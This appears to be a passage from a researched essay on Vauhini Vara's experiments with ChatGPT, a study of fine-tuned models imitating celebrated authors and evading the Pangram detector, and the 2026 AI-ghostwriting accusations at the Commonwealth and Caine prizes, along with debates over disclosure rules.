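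The exchange is funny and vividly illustrates her point about influence, but it can't establish that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to protect its chief executive. A chatbot trained to be agreeable might recommend a gentler portrait of anyone. Vara says only that such products may be predisposed to favour their own industry. The effect on a writer could be the same whatever the cause. She cites a Cornell University experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with help from a model fine-tuned to take one side. She reports that those who had this help were twice as likely to end up on the model's side.

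### What she admits to

Several headlines presented the conversations at face value, including KQED's *Vauhini Vara’s Examines Selfhood with Assistance from ChatGPT*. In *ChatGPT may be polite, but it’s not cooperating with you*, a Guardian essay of May 2025, Vara protested that her goal "had been critique, not collaboration", but she also wondered whether the misunderstanding was hers.

By June she had come to think that the book itself had turned out to be complicit in the companies' rise, though the coverage had upset her at first, she told Srikanthan in *Vauhini Vara on Big Tech, AI and digital selfhood*. Some readers had perhaps believed ChatGPT's claim that it was there to help. Others took her example as permission to go on using the products. She said she had meant to be the book's villain, and that her friend Sanam Emami, who argues in it for boycotting Amazon, was closer to its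 hero.

Vara freely admits that she is complicit as a user, a position she shares with everyone else who has an Amazon account. Her role as the author of "Ghosts" is more unusual, because she gave OpenAI a moving piece of literature made with its product, which very few customers could do. Dixit's email shows that somebody at the company saw the essay's value. When she discusses the essay, she mostly says that readers missed its critique and that their enthusiasm unsettled her. She hasn't said she wishes she had never written it. At the Internet Archive talk, she defended using AI text in *Searches* as the only way she could express what she wanted to, while welcoming readers who object to paying for it. She also thought it fair to say that one could criticise the companies without printing their products' output.

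She has not given up the products either. She told *Processing* that she never uses AI for prose she calls her own, but she does ask ChatGPT for the sort of thing she would look up on Google, such as a word on the tip of her tongue. She has left every social network except Bluesky and is trying to use Amazon less, which is awkward because her mother shares the account. She would have left X sooner, but somebody at her publisher pointed out that she had 15,000 followers there and a book coming out, so she waited until a couple of months after publication.

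## Have her claims about AI writing held up

Chakrabarty and colleagues quoted Vara's line about ChatGPT's polite, predictable voice. They tested whether a model would lose that voice if it was trained on a single author's books, and whether readers would then prefer its writing to a human imitator's.

### Fifty authors in 450 words

The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Each excerpt imitated one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz. The writers received twenty sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage from which to write their own version. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt, with no further training.

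The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors, all living. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o summarise every passage. Then they trained a separate version of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the test passages out of the training data.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer imitation.

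Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers pick the AI excerpt 74% of the time, its odds are 74 to 26 (about 2.85) and the human excerpt's odds are 26 to 74 (about 0.35). Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. A ratio of 1 is a tie, and anything below 1 favours the humans. The ratio makes a lead look bigger than it is, because every vote for one excerpt also counts against the other. The table therefore adds the AI's approximate share of the choices. For prompting, that share is calculated from the odds ratios by the same arithmetic.

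| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | AI's share | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the AI was only prompted, the trained writers shared Vara's opinion of its prose and chose the human excerpt about three times in four. The general readers already leaned towards the AI on quality, so most people may not share her view of great style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, though the trained writers did so only modestly on quality (58%). The general readers hardly agreed with one another about which excerpts were better, so their preference seems to reflect a general leaning more than a shared standard.

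Pangram, an AI detector (software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text), flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removed the habits, especially clichés, that made the AI text detectable. Training a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. The writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but the $81 doesn't include the human work of turning raw text into a novel.

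Vara said that companies chose AI's bland voice, and these results support her. They also mean that blandness is no longer a good reason to expect readers to prefer human prose.

### Vara against a model of herself

Vara wrote about the study for The New Yorker in December 2025, and persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete too. Cooperman (2026) reports in *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate* that the researchers trained a model on Vara's published writing and gave it summaries of four passages from her unfinished novel. Vara preferred some of the model's versions to her own. She then asked friends to compare the passages blind, and several guessed wrong on all four. One of them praised a quip by the model as "your distinct style of wry humor". Others thought the model had written her passages, which they called "verbose and heavy on cliché" or said "sounds like a book report".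 According to Literary Hub, even Karan Mahajan, who has known her writing for decades, could not tell the two apart.

Somebody guessing at random would get all four wrong one time in sixteen. If several people in a small circle did so, they probably weren't guessing but had a firm idea of how Vara sounds, which the model fitted better than she did. This is plausible because a model trained on her published work picks up the habits that recur there, while a novelist working on a new book may be trying to get away from them. Her friends also knew that a machine had written some of the passages, and they looked for faults. The model didn't have to decide what should happen in a scene, since Vara had already done that.

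The other imitated authors were less impressed. Sigrid Nunez said of the AI's imitation of her, "it's not me." A Dominican novelist objected that the AI had used *pito*, Spanish for "whistle", as slang for "penis", a usage he had never heard in all his years in the diaspora. The mistake supports Vara's argument that a writer writes from a particular place in the world, but few readers outside that community would have noticed it.

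Cooperman's best example comes from Han Kang's *The White Book*, in which a mother begs her newborn baby not to die. The prompted AI gave her "a chant that carried the weight of her being". The fine-tuned AI had her say, "Live, please live. Go on living and become my son." Cooperman thought the fine-tuned version was definitely better, and it is. But the baby in Han's book is a girl, the elder sister whom the narrator never met. GPT-3 had invented a sister's life for Vara in much the same way.

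Mauk, a writer who discussed the study on Substack, objects that it deals only in paragraphs. Nobody goes to a bookshop to buy a paragraph of Han Kang, he argues, and a short passage can succeed on mood alone. He doubts that a model could carry characters and motives through a whole story without somebody steering it, though he admits he doesn't know. (He also says that both groups of readers strongly preferred the humans before fine-tuning. In the latest version of the study, only the trained writers did.)

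The study used models from 2024, so it can't show what current ones can do at length. Research on longer texts suggests that plot can reveal when a model wrote a story. In the experiment with New Yorker stories, Li and colleagues found that the chatbot version of OLMo moved from topic to topic in more even steps than human writers did. Ghosal (2026) goes further in *The Melodrama of AI Authorship*, arguing from her own research that language models produce uniform, emotionally flat prose "without exception". Trained writers preferred the excerpts from fine-tuned models to their colleagues' work, which is evidence against her claim, but it may still be true of whole stories from ordinary chatbots.

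### The Commonwealth prize

In 2026 Vara reported on some complete stories that would largely answer Mauk if the accusations about them were true. That May, the Commonwealth Foundation named Jamir Nazir of Trinidad the Caribbean winner of its short story prize. The British magazine Granta published his story, "The Serpent in the Grove", about a man who tries and fails to kill his wife. Within days Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, ran it through Pangram "off a hunch", as The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports, and Pangram flagged all of it.

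Other readers pointed to the story's dashes, about 28 in 3,385 words, and to its many sentences of the form "not this, but that". According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), Granta asked the chatbot Claude about the story and got the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". None of this is strong evidence, because plenty of people like dashes, including Vara, who published an ode to them in The New York Times that June, and a general chatbot can give a confident answer about a text's origin without a reliable way to determine it.

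For an article in The Atlantic, Vara asked Jenna Russell, a doctoral candidate who also works for Pangram, to run the prize's winning stories since 2012 through its software. In the passage that Longreads excerpts, Vara reports that Pangram flagged only four of them: three of the five regional winners from 2026, including Nazir's, and one winner from 2025. It marked at least 88% of the text in each as likely to be AI-generated.

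This makes it harder to explain the result as a simple bias in the software. If Pangram mistook Caribbean, African or Asian prose for a machine's, it should have flagged winners from before ChatGPT too. If it wrongly flags one human story in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent of one another, it would flag three or more out of five human stories only about once in 100,000 tries. But the mistakes may not be independent. Judges who like a certain style could choose several stories written in it, and Pangram could be wrong about all of them for the same reason. The older stories had also been online for years, so the company could have trained its software on some of them as examples of human writing.

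Vara acknowledged that the results might be "fatally flawed". If they weren't, she suggested, writers could be discovering "an enforcement loophole". An editor can prove plagiarism by finding the original text, but text newly generated by a model has no original, so it is hard to refute a writer who denies using a model.

Nazir denies it. He says the story came from childhood memories and that detectors wrongly flag polished human prose. He told the Observer that chronic illness keeps him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates his work and edits it very little by keyboard. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, notes that he has praised language models in public, which made people more likely to suspect him, but this isn't evidence about the story.

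The foundation declined to use AI tools in its inquiry because of concerns about ownership and consent. It interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June its director-general announced that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories" (Farook, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026). Nazir then became the overall winner, chosen from 7,806 entries (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). Granta has stopped publishing the prize's winners. The foundation stands by its decision but has delayed opening the next competition until January 2027 to review the rules (Commonwealth Foundation, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*).

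### The Caine Prize

In October an editor at The Atlantic ran another winning story through Pangram, and the magazine asked Vara to look into it. The story, "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza, had just won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. Pangram flagged all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem. According to James Folta's summary of her article in Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026), the magazine also checked every previous Caine winner and other work by Kundizeza, and Pangram labelled all of it human. Based on this and her own close reading, Vara suggested that somebody had probably used AI to write the story.

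Kundizeza denied it at once. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* that he said the story was entirely his own work and drew on his family's life during the country's economic collapse. He thought detection software might be biased against people like him. He also rejected the comparison with his earlier writing, saying that an author can change styles or improve a great deal in five years. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, told Vara, "I want proof that does not come from a machine."

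On 11 November the Caine Prize announced that the award stands. The review team interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the data stored with his drafts. The drafts were four Word documents, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing from April to June 2025. The review found no evidence of generative AI. Kundizeza told the Associated Press that he felt "relieved" (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

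The files are better evidence than a detector's score in one respect, because they come from the writing of this story. But they can't show whether a writer thought of a sentence or copied it from another screen. The prize's announcement gives the number of drafts but doesn't describe what changed between them, which would have been more persuasive. Still, the case against Kundizeza consisted of one program's result and a critic's reading, and nobody has shown that he used AI.

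The Chakrabarty study gives the accusers little support. Pangram made no mistakes about the study's human writers, but they all lived in the United States and came through similar programmes, so this is little evidence of how accurate it would be for a writer in Harare or Port of Spain.

### Who gets accused?

Kejera, whom the Commonwealth judges shortlisted in 2020, objects that Pangram's scan of the old winners went ahead without the authors' express permission, and that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write "non-standard" English. The 2023 Stanford research that Kejera cites tested other detectors on essays by learners of English. It's a good reason to distrust detectors in general but doesn't show how well Pangram does with fiction. The foundation sided with Kejera on permission when it decided not to use such tools.

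Some commentators had said that Nazir's story won because prize judges like a postcolonial formula that any chatbot could follow. Kejera reread every winning story since 2012 to check. They shared features such as little plot and much yearning for distant relatives, but they also included a Kafkaesque story of imprisonment, a tale told backwards and a science fiction dystopia. Kejera concluded that they were hardly formulaic. This is the judgment of one interested reader, but it is based on more reading than most of the commentary was.

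In The New Yorker, Katy Waldman described "The Serpent in the Grove" as full of the clichés of "postcolonial melodrama". Ghosal replies that American reviewers have long used "melodrama" to dismiss writers from marginalised groups whose prose is lavish and openly emotional. If readers now also take such prose as a sign of AI, those writers will face suspicion as well as prejudice. The Radical Books Collective, which runs book clubs and literary events, was harsher, calling the accusations "digital lynchings".

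Kejera also mentions that the case against Kundizeza included "the presence of stereotypes about African life common among outsiders". This resembles what Vara found when ChatGPT wrote about her father's village. But models learned such stereotypes from people, and people still write them, sometimes about their own countries. Stereotypes are therefore a poor way to tell whether AI wrote a story, though they are a fair reason to criticise it.

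James O'Sullivan, a scholar who studies literary style with computers, saw warning signs in Nazir's sentences. But he argues, in posts that Global Voices quotes, that a detector's screenshot and a Bluesky post should not be enough to publicly name somebody as a fraud. Vara's articles involved much more work than that, but they still put a named writer's honesty in doubt on evidence that could not settle the matter. She could reply that a prize takes money and attention away from other writers, so reporters can't ignore signs of cheating. That is a good reason to investigate, but a weaker one for publishing a probable conclusion about one man before the prize has examined his drafts.

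### What should a writer have to tell?

The accused writers allegedly used AI and hid it, whereas Vara used bold type in "Ghosts" to separate her sentences from GPT-3's. From 2027, the Caine Prize will require declarations about AI from shortlisted writers and from publishers who submit stories. It will also publish its procedure for handling future concerns.

A declaration has to distinguish acceptable help from ghostwriting, and people disagree about where the line is. Jarrel de Matas, who teaches health humanities at the University of Texas Medical Branch, told Global Voices that writers may use AI for spelling, outlines or research if they disclose it, but that asking it for ideas gives it authority over the creative process. The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival forbids entrants to its story contest to use language models even for editing or summarising. Such a strict rule could be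 awkward for writers who dictate, as Nazir does, because many dictation programs now punctuate and tidy the text they transcribe.

Detectors can't do much to enforce such rules against a determined cheat. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, text from fine-tuned models, which cost $81 to produce, got past Pangram 97% of the time. Unless detectors can now recognize such text, they will mostly catch people who used an ordinary chatbot and people whose own prose resembles a chatbot's.

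It is also uncertain how much disclosure would matter to readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that courts might let AI companies train on copyrighted books if AI-written text is prominently labelled, in the hope that informed readers will choose human work. But their judges weren't told which texts were AI-written, so the study can't show whether labels would have changed any votes. They also point out that some readers might choose the AI version anyway if it were much cheaper. Vara's hope that readers will care depends on how they would respond to disclosure, though her view that a reader of AI prose loses the connection to a human writer does not.

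Folta would rather writers not experiment with AI at all. He counts three major literary prizes that AI accusations tainted in 2026, the third being the Prix Goncourt, and says that generative AI is poisoning the literary well for everyone. Kundizeza's month under suspicion is a good example of the harm he means. But a ban on experiments would mainly affect writers who are open about them, as Vara was, while people who use AI in secret would carry on. Folta's position makes more sense as a worry about the example these experiments set, because each admired one makes the tools more respectable, including for people who don't intend to show readers which words came from a machine.
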